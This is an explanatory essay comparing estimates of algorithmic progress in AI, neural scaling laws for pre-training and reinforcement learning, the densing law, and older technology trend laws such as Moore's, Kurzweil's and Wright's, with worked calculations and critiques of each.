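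Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model on these tests rose between 3× and 18× a year. This cost can rise even as tokens get cheaper. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the bill rises tenfold. On GPQA, yearly progress among models with the best scores for their cost falls from 1.30 to 0.68 on the log-odds scale once cost is held constant, so higher spending accounts for about half of the progress. In mathematics, yearly progress falls only from 2.6 to 2.2.

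Energy use offers a check that doesn't depend on sellers' margins. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) studied how much useful work models do for the energy they consume, focusing on models that people run on their own machines. It found a 3.1-fold gain on fixed hardware from 2023 to 2025. *The Price of Progress* cites this as similar to its own 3×, but a 3.1-fold gain over two years is only about 1.8× a year. Energy use therefore supports a lead for algorithms over chips, but a smaller one.

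### Why catching up is faster still

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which summarises several benchmarks. For each score level, the author selects the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and draws a line through them. The slope is the rate of progress at that level. The median slope for models from 2023 to 2025 is 16× a year. An average using weights the author chose is about 60× a year, which means the compute needed halves about every two months.

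Lines fitted to so few models can give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute, which Epoch AI notes implies a yearly rate of 5¹², or 244 million. In the LessWrong discussion of the same essay, a critic objected to measuring progress from models like Grok. The reply was that several score levels still show falls of 16-fold to 26-fold a year without the doubtful models. For the following year, the author more cautiously expected 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

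Catch-up can run this fast because the first system to reach a capability usually takes a great deal of compute, much of which turns out to be unnecessary. OpenAI compares this to a cycle in chip making, where a company first gets a new design to work and then refines it. The prices in *The Price of Progress* fit this pattern. The cost of a given GPQA score fell 31× a year among the highest-scoring models, but only 1.7× among the lowest-scoring.

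Followers can also learn from the leader by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Most estimates include only the student's compute, so the saving looks like progress even though training the teacher also took compute. Distillation mainly helps a smaller model approach its teacher's performance. It doesn't let developers surpass the best existing models with the same compute, so a catch-up rate of 20× or 60× does not belong in a calculation of how fast frontier systems improve.

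Some of the speed is probably not real too, since developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks these estimates depend on. But the best models sometimes improve without more training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which does better than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

### How much of the progress is data

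Most of these estimates measure the progress that added compute doesn't explain, so they combine the effects of new methods and better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and at 10× a year the newer model should be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI's essay points out that the two designs don't differ nearly enough to explain this, and suggests that most of the gain comes from data.

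Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) is the best-known statement of this argument. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having a practically identical architecture and training setup. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people test. He admits he offers no detailed evidence. He suspects Llama 2 would do better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill nobody measures. If so, part of the measured progress comes from training models on material that resembles the tests.

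"Better data" covers several kinds of work:

- Filtering and deduplication remove junk and repeated copies from text that developers collect from the web.
- Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training, often as worked problems in mathematics or code. Distillation can work this way, with the larger model writing the examples.
- Experts, including doctors and people with PhDs, write questions and model answers. Millidge puts the revenue of two companies that sell such labelling, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each.
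- Reinforcement-learning environments are practice settings in which a model attempts a task and learns from whether it succeeded. Developers build copies of websites, browsers and file systems for this purpose.

According to Epoch AI's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, which complicates the comparison with chips. An estimate in FLOP doesn't include this spending, so a laboratory that pays for better examples and then needs less compute appears to have made free progress. Its total costs may have fallen much less than its compute use.

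Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, does roughly this. The experimenters took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models from scratch with the combinations. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted) to UltraFineWeb (pages from scrapes of the whole web that a classifier predicts will be useful). Each model's score was its average over ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

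With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the six years and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the doublings. Data contributed 1.51× a year and recipes 1.24×, but their gains overlap, and changing both together gave 1.57×. Over the same period, the price-performance of chips improved by something like 1.3× to 1.5× a year. So in this experiment recipes alone improved no faster than chips, and software was slightly ahead only with better data.

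The result probably understates what happens in large laboratories. These runs were over a million times smaller than frontier ones, and they left out post-training, synthetic data and expert data. Much research on model design also aims to keep very large training runs stable, which doesn't help small runs. Data gains might shrink with size, however, because junk data uses up capacity that a large model can spare more easily than a small one. The choice of tests also affects the result. The Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of it helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

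A second, rougher breakdown supports the same conclusion. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay whose author disclaims any expertise in training models, examines nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2. Training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay attributes 6× of this to cheaper hardware, 5× to better learning algorithms, 2.5× to code that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8× to better data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total. But 5× over seven years is about 1.26× a year, close to the 1.24× that the experimenters measured.

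The essay also points out that multiplying hardware and software gains can count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and delays in the links between them cut the share of computing power it uses from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then raise that share back to 60%. They may record a 1.5× software gain, but the company's growth in compute already includes it. Such gains are also limited, because a company can't use more than 100% of its computing power.

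If data has produced most of the gain, its supply matters as much as the supply of chips. Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, and choosing better parts of it can only help so much. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to read the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than reading a bigger, poorer collection once. Synthetic data might get around this limit. The experimenters didn't test it, but they say they have no particular reason to think it will fail. People can make more expert examples and practice environments, but each new one costs money, and Millidge expects that covering every human skill this way would be extremely slow and expensive. He also sees signs that new model designs and training methods are contributing more again, which could make up for slower gains from data.

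### The estimates side by side

Some of these figures measure the compute for training a model and others the cost of running one, and only some include post-training. The similar values near 3× therefore confirm each other less strongly than they appear to. In the table, a rate of 3× means the same result took a third as much compute, money or energy a year later.

| Estimate | Rate per year | Period | What was held fixed | Interval |
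|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (history) | 1.7× | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | none given |
| Epoch AI, image recognition (history) | 2.5× | up to 2022 | ImageNet performance, from a fitted formula | not shown here |
| Ho and colleagues (history) | 3× | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts, pre-training only | 1.5–64× |
| *The Price of Progress*, open-weight best buys | 3× | 2024–2025 | Benchmark score, after removing hardware gains | 1.4–7.9× (90%) |
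| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | 1.8× | 2023–2025 | Hardware; the gain is in work per unit of energy | not shown here |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57× | 2019–2025 | Average score on ten easy tests, small runs | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16–60× | 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis index score | 2–200× (80%, around a forecast of 20×) |
| Epoch AI, one author's guess | 10× | current | Capability, counting all training compute | 2–50× (80%) |
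| AI chips sold, for comparison | 1.49× | 2023–2025 | One dollar of spending | 1.36–1.66× (90%) |

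## The case that scaling laws are the deeper regularity

Cheaper chips and better methods both let a developer do more useful computation for the same money. But some researchers think the lasting regularity is how error falls as computation grows. This relation has kept much the same shape since 2020, even though chips, model designs and training data have all changed.

The error here is the loss. If a model assigns probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its loss on a text is the average over all the tokens. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand.

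### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the formula

The two studies that established these laws are history by now, but later work still uses their formulas. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power of whichever resource was holding the model back:

loss ∝ N^(−0.076) for parameters, D^(−0.095) for training tokens, C^(−0.050) for compute

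In a power law, every doubling cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by 5%, and doubling the compute cut it by 3.4%, so halving the loss would take 20 doublings of compute, or a million times as much. At a given size, a network's depth and width made little difference. Models that better predicted the kind of text they were trained on also better predicted other kinds, with a roughly constant penalty. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), researchers soon extended the law to images, video and mathematics.

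Kaplan and colleagues advised using extra compute mostly for bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed this advice, and several of the largest models of the time, including GPT-3, were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute budget. They thought Kaplan's team had gone wrong by using losses measured partway through long training runs to estimate the results of shorter ones. A network's loss drops as its learning rate is lowered towards the end of a run, so a midway reading makes a short run look worse than it would have been. Many of Kaplan's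 models were also very small. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did clearly better on a wide range of tests.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains the disagreement differently. Kaplan's team didn't count the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers, which can make up a large part of a small model. Hoffmann's formula gives something close to Kaplan's advice when it is applied to models of the same small sizes and the embedding parameters are left out.

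That formula is the one Ho and colleagues built on, with a floor E added:

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

The floor is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms, one for size and one for data, are the reducible error. Compute C is about 6ND because each parameter takes two FLOP per token to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For a fixed C, the number of tokens is C/(6N), and the loss becomes

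L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the size term but raises the data term, because it leaves less compute for reading text. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best split:

α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β)

Solving for N and D shows that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula makes both terms fall at the same rate, which leaves a law with compute as the only variable:

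L(C) = E + K·C^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α+β)

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses α ≈ β ≈ 0.35. With these values, N and D both grow as the square root of C, and κ is 0.175. Each doubling of compute cuts the reducible error by 11%, and halving that error takes about 52 times the compute.

The details are less settled than the overall shape. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce Hoffmann's fit of this formula and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Hoffmann's reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann's team probably ran fewer than 500. The corrected fit agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that couples size and data, as Kaplan's did, and that mostly extrapolates better than Hoffmann's.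 For predictions far outside the fitted range, the new formula cut the error about sixfold on one version of a set of training runs, but by only 6% on another version of the same set.

The recommended split of compute between model size and training tokens may not matter much. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) notes that the Llama 3 models performed very strongly after training on ten times as many tokens as Hoffmann's rule recommends. Its preliminary results suggest that performance depends mostly on total compute, however developers divide it. If so, the case for scaling laws is stronger, because L(C) would also hold for models that don't use the split assumed in its derivation.

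### Lu's efficiency doublings

If the curve stays fixed, progress depends on how cheaply developers can move along it. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, makes this argument by separating two meanings of compute. Logical compute is the work that a plain version of the model would need, with every parameter active and every number at the same precision. Physical resources are the power and time that a developer actually uses:

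power × time = logical compute / efficiency

Suppose a company switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and reaches the same loss with half the energy. On Lu's reading, the logical compute hasn't changed, so the company is at the same point on the scaling curve. If we counted the 8-bit arithmetic as less compute, every engineering improvement would seem to change the law. Lu breaks efficiency down into chips, number formats, model design and the software that keeps the chips in use.

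Each further cut in error takes more logical compute than the last, so a developer with limited power and time needs efficiency to keep doubling. Lu compares this to Moore's law, which he sees as an expectation that an industry organised itself around, but he says AI has no agreed pace of doubling.

To see what doublings achieve, Lu assumes that physical resources stay constant from year to year and that efficiency doubles b times a year. After t years, the accumulated compute and the fraction X of the reducible error that remains are

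C(t)/C₀ = 1 + (2^(bt) − 1) / (b·ln 2)

X(t) = (C(t)/C₀)^(−κ)

With one doubling every two years, b is 0.5. After ten years, 2⁵ − 1 is 31, and dividing by 0.347 gives about 89. Adding the starting compute brings the developer's total to about 90 times what it started with. Lu sets κ at 0.063, and 90^(−0.063) is 0.75. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with κ = 0.175.

| Efficiency doubles | Compute after ten years | Reducible error left, κ = 0.063 | Reducible error left, κ = 0.175 |
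|---|---|---|---|
| never | 11× | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| every two years | 90× | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| every 16 months | 347× | 0.69 | 0.36 |

So exponential growth in inputs reduces error slowly. With Lu's exponent, doubling every 16 months gives over 30 times as much compute as no doubling, but the remaining error is still 0.69 instead of 0.86. The exponent matters even more than the doubling rate. A developer with no efficiency gains and κ = 0.175 ends up with less error than one with the fastest doublings and κ = 0.063. Lu gives no source for 0.063. It is close to Kaplan's 0.050, but Kaplan's formula has no floor, so its exponent describes the whole loss and understates how fast the reducible part falls.

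The formula also adds up ten years of compute as if a single model could use all of it. If each year's model used only that year's compute, the figures for κ = 0.063 would be 1.00, 0.80 and 0.72, and a developer with a fixed budget and no efficiency gains would make no progress. This strengthens Lu's case, but training budgets have been growing fast. Repeated doublings are strictly necessary only once spending levels off, and Lu accepts that larger clusters can provide some of the needed growth in compute until then.

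### Why a power law?

If scaling laws are deeper than the other trends, there should be a reason that error follows a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network learns separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list, that it either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most often useful skills first. Suppose the k-th most useful skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(a+1)). A model with the first n skills still makes errors on tokens that need the others, and adding up those shares gives an error proportional to n^(−a). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the total number of parameters N, so the error falls as N^(−a).

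They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an odd or even number, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. The network mastered individual subtasks suddenly, at different points in training, while its average loss fell smoothly as a power law. So the mechanism can work, but they built the separate skills and their frequencies into the task.

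The evidence from real language models is much weaker. In a family of public models called Pythia, loss fell as model size grew, with an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts that the frequency of the kth most common skill falls as k^(−1.083). Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by which of the smallest model's parameters mattered for predicting them and treated each group as a skill. Group sizes fell with an exponent of 1.24, which they estimated to be uncertain by 0.2 or more. This agrees with the theory, but so would many other values. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, so the theory holds only if most predictions draw on several skills. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

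The theory also predicts that the data exponent is smaller than the size exponent. A network learns a skill only after seeing enough examples of it, so a size exponent of a gives a data exponent of a/(a+1). Kaplan measured a size exponent of 0.076, which implies a data exponent of 0.071, but the measured data exponent was 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival, the Domino model, in which the exponents for size and training steps are equal, and argues that this fits published results better. However, if the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k, both models predict that larger networks don't improve at all, which is plainly wrong.

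Another explanation, as Michaud and colleagues summarise it, is Sharma and Kaplan's, which relates the exponent to the dimension d of the surface on which the data lie. In d dimensions, halving the gaps between points takes 2^d times as many points, so a network that approximates a function piece by piece improves slowly when d is large. Testing this on language would require measuring d independently of the exponent. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* calls the reason for the power law unclear, and says that explanations of simpler errors, such as squared error, are hard to extend to the loss of language models. Scaling laws are therefore well measured but have no agreed cause, which makes it hard to predict where they will stop.

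### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

All of this concerns pre-training, but developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning from practice tasks. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the compute for this stage grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law and found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than a power law:

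R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. The model has made half of its total gain when C reaches C_mid, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

For large C, the formula simplifies to

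A − R ≈ (A − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^B

So the distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power of compute, just as the reducible error does in pre-training. But Hoffmann's floor is supposed to be a property of the text, while Khatri's ceiling depends on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led at small budgets also fell behind at larger ones. This is a problem for the view that the relation between compute and error persists whatever the method, since here the method determines how far compute can improve a model.

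These curves also hold over a much shorter range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most runs stop long before the plateau, so a simpler law will do, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

Both laws fitted the data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. Beyond the data, their predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and average scores, but varied more for coding and planning. The simpler law must eventually fail, because a success rate can't go above 100%. Kaplan's relation for pre-training held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

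The difference may arise partly because a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, which changes as its behaviour changes, whereas web text stays the same while a model trains on it. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examined agents in the game Craftax and found that individual fits were accurate, but no single law described the best use of compute throughout training. It argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments. The evidence from board games is more hopeful. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that the frequencies of positions in games played by AlphaZero, a program that learns by self-play, follow a power law much like the one Michaud's theory needs. Even so, it reports no known complete explanation of scaling in any kind of reinforcement learning.

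Less is settled about test-time compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer, for example by writing out longer reasoning. Lu expects a similar relation there but says the field hasn't agreed on its mathematical form. The figures from *The Price of Progress* show that some recent progress came from higher spending per test run, but they don't give a curve that anyone could extend with confidence.

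### The densing law

Some researchers have proposed a successor to Moore's law that builds on scaling laws. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compare a model with a reference family and define its capability density as

density = parameters the reference would need for the same score / parameters the model has

A model with 2 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. A formula like Hoffmann's, fitted to small reference models trained for the purpose, relates size to loss on test answers. An S-shaped curve, fitted to stronger existing models, relates that loss to test score. Working backwards through both gives the reference size for any score.

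Among 29 open models, density rose from below 0.1 for Llama-1, released in February 2023, to about 3 for the best models of 2024, with the highest density doubling about every 3.3 months. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, describes the published version, which covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, or about 11× a year. Xiao and colleagues combine the 3.3-month rate with an estimate that computing power at a fixed price doubles every 2.1 years, and conclude that the largest effective model a given chip budget can run doubles every 88 days. Chips contribute only about a ninth of those doublings.

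Moore's law and the density trend both describe packing more into a fixed space, but density also rises when developers spend more on training. The reference size assumes a trillion training tokens, while Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Hoffmann's formula implies that a small model trained on more text can match a larger one trained on less. Some of the trend therefore comes from developers paying more for training to make models cheaper to run, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the trend largely to more and better data.

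They also suggest that such improvements raise the exponent α. If so, developers would be changing the curve, and Lu would be wrong to describe steady movement along a fixed one. Density can't be used to tell whether α has changed, because a larger exponent and a smaller constant A both raise density.

The trend also depends on the choice of tests. Xiao and colleagues used five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and say that other benchmarks or reference models would change the rate. They excluded instruction-tuned models because the tuning data may resemble the tests, but acknowledge that some pre-training data has the same problem.

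*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year someone founded an obscure institution. Identifying one year in a span of 500 takes about nine bits of information, which a model has to store. Among 100 open models, newer ones recalled no more than older ones of the same size. The measured gain was 0.0013 a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas Li calculates that the densing law predicts 0.0129. Li's claim that this falsifies the law goes too far, because Xiao's benchmarks test different abilities and Li accepts that density has risen for reasoning. But the result does limit the law to skills that better training can compress.

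### Lower error and new abilities

The main objection to treating scaling laws as the basic regularity is that a model's loss doesn't show what the model can do. A fall in reducible error to 0.75 of its old value doesn't show whether the model can now fix a bug or check a proof. Lower loss does mean better prediction and so better compression of text, which some researchers take as a sign of understanding.

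The average loss also combines very different tokens. Michaud and colleagues found that Pythia models predicted many tokens almost perfectly, but that these tokens contributed little to the mean. Most of the loss came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had given a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. Some of these may be unpredictable. A new skill that helps on a few tokens would hardly change the average, so the loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly.

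One reply is that the abruptness often comes from how people score tests. Suppose a task takes ten steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time, but at 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady improvement in the steps looks like a jump in the result, and even slow reductions in error can matter a lot. As Michaud and colleagues note, Schaeffer and colleagues have argued that many apparent jumps come from the choice of score. Not all jumps need have this cause. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models performed poorly while gradually building up useful internal features, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

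A more practical reply is that researchers can measure the link between loss and ability. Xiao and colleagues fitted their S-shaped curve to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and it predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions. But the curve is nearly flat at both ends, and most of their small reference models scored no better than random guessing, so they needed stronger models to see where scores began to rise. Forecasting ability from loss therefore works for tests that some existing models already partly pass. For an ability no model has shown yet, Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often that ability would help predict the training text, but they didn't forecast any ability this way.

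## Whether technology trends are laws, learning effects or products of spending

Researchers disagree about why a model's error falls as a power of compute and about what caused Moore's law. Some see Moore's law as one example of a pattern found throughout technology, and expect computing to keep getting cheaper even if transistors stop shrinking. Others think chip makers produced the trend by working to shared targets and spending more and more on research.

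### Kurzweil's law and the century-long chart

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology evolves much as life does, with each generation of tools helping people make the next. A method such as shrinking transistors improves exponentially until it reaches its limits, then a different method takes over. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself rises.

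His main evidence is the chart of computing per dollar, which in this version plots 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He counts five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. By his account, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, and another technology to take over.

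The economist William Nordhaus built a more careful series than Kurzweil, who picked famous machines. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) describes his method. Nordhaus converted each machine's speed into standard 32-bit operations, then worked out what a second of its time costs, assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 machine therefore costs about $200 a year, or $0.000028 for each of its 7.2 million working seconds. Dividing the cost per second by the machine's operations per second gives the cost of one operation.

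*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus) estimates that computing has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the standard used. The growth was not smooth. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) finds perhaps a tenfold gain in the century before the Second World War, then growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time implies a 10,000-fold gain between 1910 and 1950, which fits Nordhaus's figures only if nearly all of it came in the 1940s. The apparent gradual acceleration in that part of Kurzweil's chart may therefore be one sudden jump averaged over forty years. The break in Nordhaus's series comes around a world war, although admirers of the chart often say that wars and depressions left no mark on it.

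Progress has not kept accelerating since 2001 either. Yearly doubling from 2006 to 2021 would have multiplied computing per dollar by about 33,000, but at the rate in Epoch AI's older study of GPUs it rose about 70-fold. That study leaves out the gains from lower precision, but even an extra factor of eight would not close the gap. Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's series to 2022 using standard processor tests and found that performance had risen about 100-fold since 2000, more slowly than Moore's law in every period. They also found that the fall in the cost of computing slowed after the mid-2010s, but that GPUs and cloud computing kept prices falling fast. Kurzweil correctly predicted that new kinds of chip would take over from ordinary processors, but the growth rate has not so far risen as he expected.

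### Wright's learning curve

An older general law makes cost depend on experience instead of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from the costs of building airplanes, that

cost = a · x^(−w)

where x is the number of units makers have produced so far. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the percentage saving is always the same. The usual explanation is that makers learn by doing. In its general form, Moore's law says that cost depends only on the date:

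cost = A · e^(−mt)

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from memory chips to beer. For each technology, they fitted the formulas to the data up to a past date and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A formula based on yearly output, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short horizons, so accumulated experience seems to matter as well as current volume. A formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast badly.

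The choice of formula mattered little, though, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when forecasts from Moore's law were too high or too low, those from Wright's law nearly always were too, and by a similar amount.

The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too, as Sahal had pointed out in 1979. If x = B·e^(gt), then t = ln(x/B)/g, and putting this into Moore's formula gives

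cost = A · (x/B)^(−m/g)

If a technology's cost falls exponentially at rate m while its cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, its cost also follows Wright's law, falling as a power w = m/g of cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues measured w directly for each technology and found that it was close to m/g. To tell Moore's law from Wright's law, they needed cases where production did not grow exponentially, and their database had too few.

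AI chips can serve as an illustration. Suppose computing per dollar grows 1.49× a year, the recent rate for chips sold, and the amount of computing power sold grows 2.5× a year. Then

w = ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 = 0.399 / 0.916 ≈ 0.44

and each doubling of output cuts unit cost by 1 − 2^(−0.44), or about 26%. The 2.5 is an assumption. Sales actually grew about 3.4× a year between 2023 and 2025, which would give w ≈ 0.32 and a saving of 20% per doubling.

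The calculation also assumes that prices follow costs, but Nvidia's margins are large enough for the two to diverge for a few years. It assumes that cumulative output grows as fast as yearly sales, which is true only after a long period of steady growth. If engineers also learn from making chips for phones and laptops, the relevant output grows more slowly and w is higher. Most importantly, the formula assumes that more output makes chips cheaper, but cheaper chips also lead people to buy more. The same numbers would appear if prices fell for an unrelated reason and buyers bought more in response.

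### How far ahead such trends can forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat Moore's law as a random walk, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus noise. A shock in one year carries over into all later years. If K is the typical size of the yearly noise, and the forecaster has m past yearly changes to estimate the trend from, then for a forecast τ years ahead

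expected squared error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from shocks that add up after the forecast is made. The second comes from a slight error in the estimated trend, which puts the forecast further off each year.

For transistors, 38 years of data show log cost falling by 0.50 a year, with K = 0.24. The central forecast is that cost falls about 150-fold (e⁵) over ten years. The expected squared error in log cost is 0.24² × (10 + 100/37) = 0.73. Its square root is 0.86, which is a factor of 2.4 in either direction, so the typical range is a fall of about 60-fold to 350-fold. With only five yearly changes in the data instead of 37, the factor would be 3.7.

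Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on thousands of forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon, as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to cluster. Once they allowed for this clustering, the model matched the data well. Technologies that improved faster also had noisier trends. This makes AI forecasts less reliable, since they usually combine fast growth with short records. For example, the chip series behind the 49% figure covers less than three years.

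The general law also looks stronger because of how researchers choose their data. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. Coal costs about what it did in 1890, after inflation. Exponential improvement is common but not universal. Forecasts have also erred in both directions. Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years, but *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which experts, Moore's law and Wright's law all predicted slower cost falls than happened.

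### Research effort and roadmaps

None of these formulas includes the people who do the work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) finds that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number had to rise by about 6.6% a year for roughly 45 years to keep the doublings coming. On this account, Moore's law looked steady because exponential growth in the number of researchers offset an exponential fall in the productivity of each.

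Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings a chip is over 30 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds over 30 million times as much density as the first did, and it shouldn't surprise us that it takes more researchers (the post uses a figure of 25 times as many). That is a fair point about how to describe the result, but it doesn't help anyone extrapolate the trend, because if each doubling takes more effort than the last, constant exponential growth needs growing effort.

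Chip makers kept increasing the effort partly because they all expected the trend to continue. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, calling Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Brooks describes how such expectations worked for memory chips, which grew in fourfold steps. Every company that sold 16K chips knew when customers would expect 64K ones. A company that moved late lost its place in new machines, and one that moved too early had to replace an expensive factory before it had paid for itself. Computer designers planned products around the memory, disks and processors they expected to be on sale two years later, so buyers were ready when the chips arrived. The industry also agreed on when to slow the schedule down.

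The schedule also discouraged alternatives. An unusual kind of computer took several years to develop, and by then ordinary machines had caught up. Brooks gives the Lisp Machine, the Connection Machine and Japan's fifth-generation project as examples. Investment therefore stayed with the established design, which helped it keep to its schedule.

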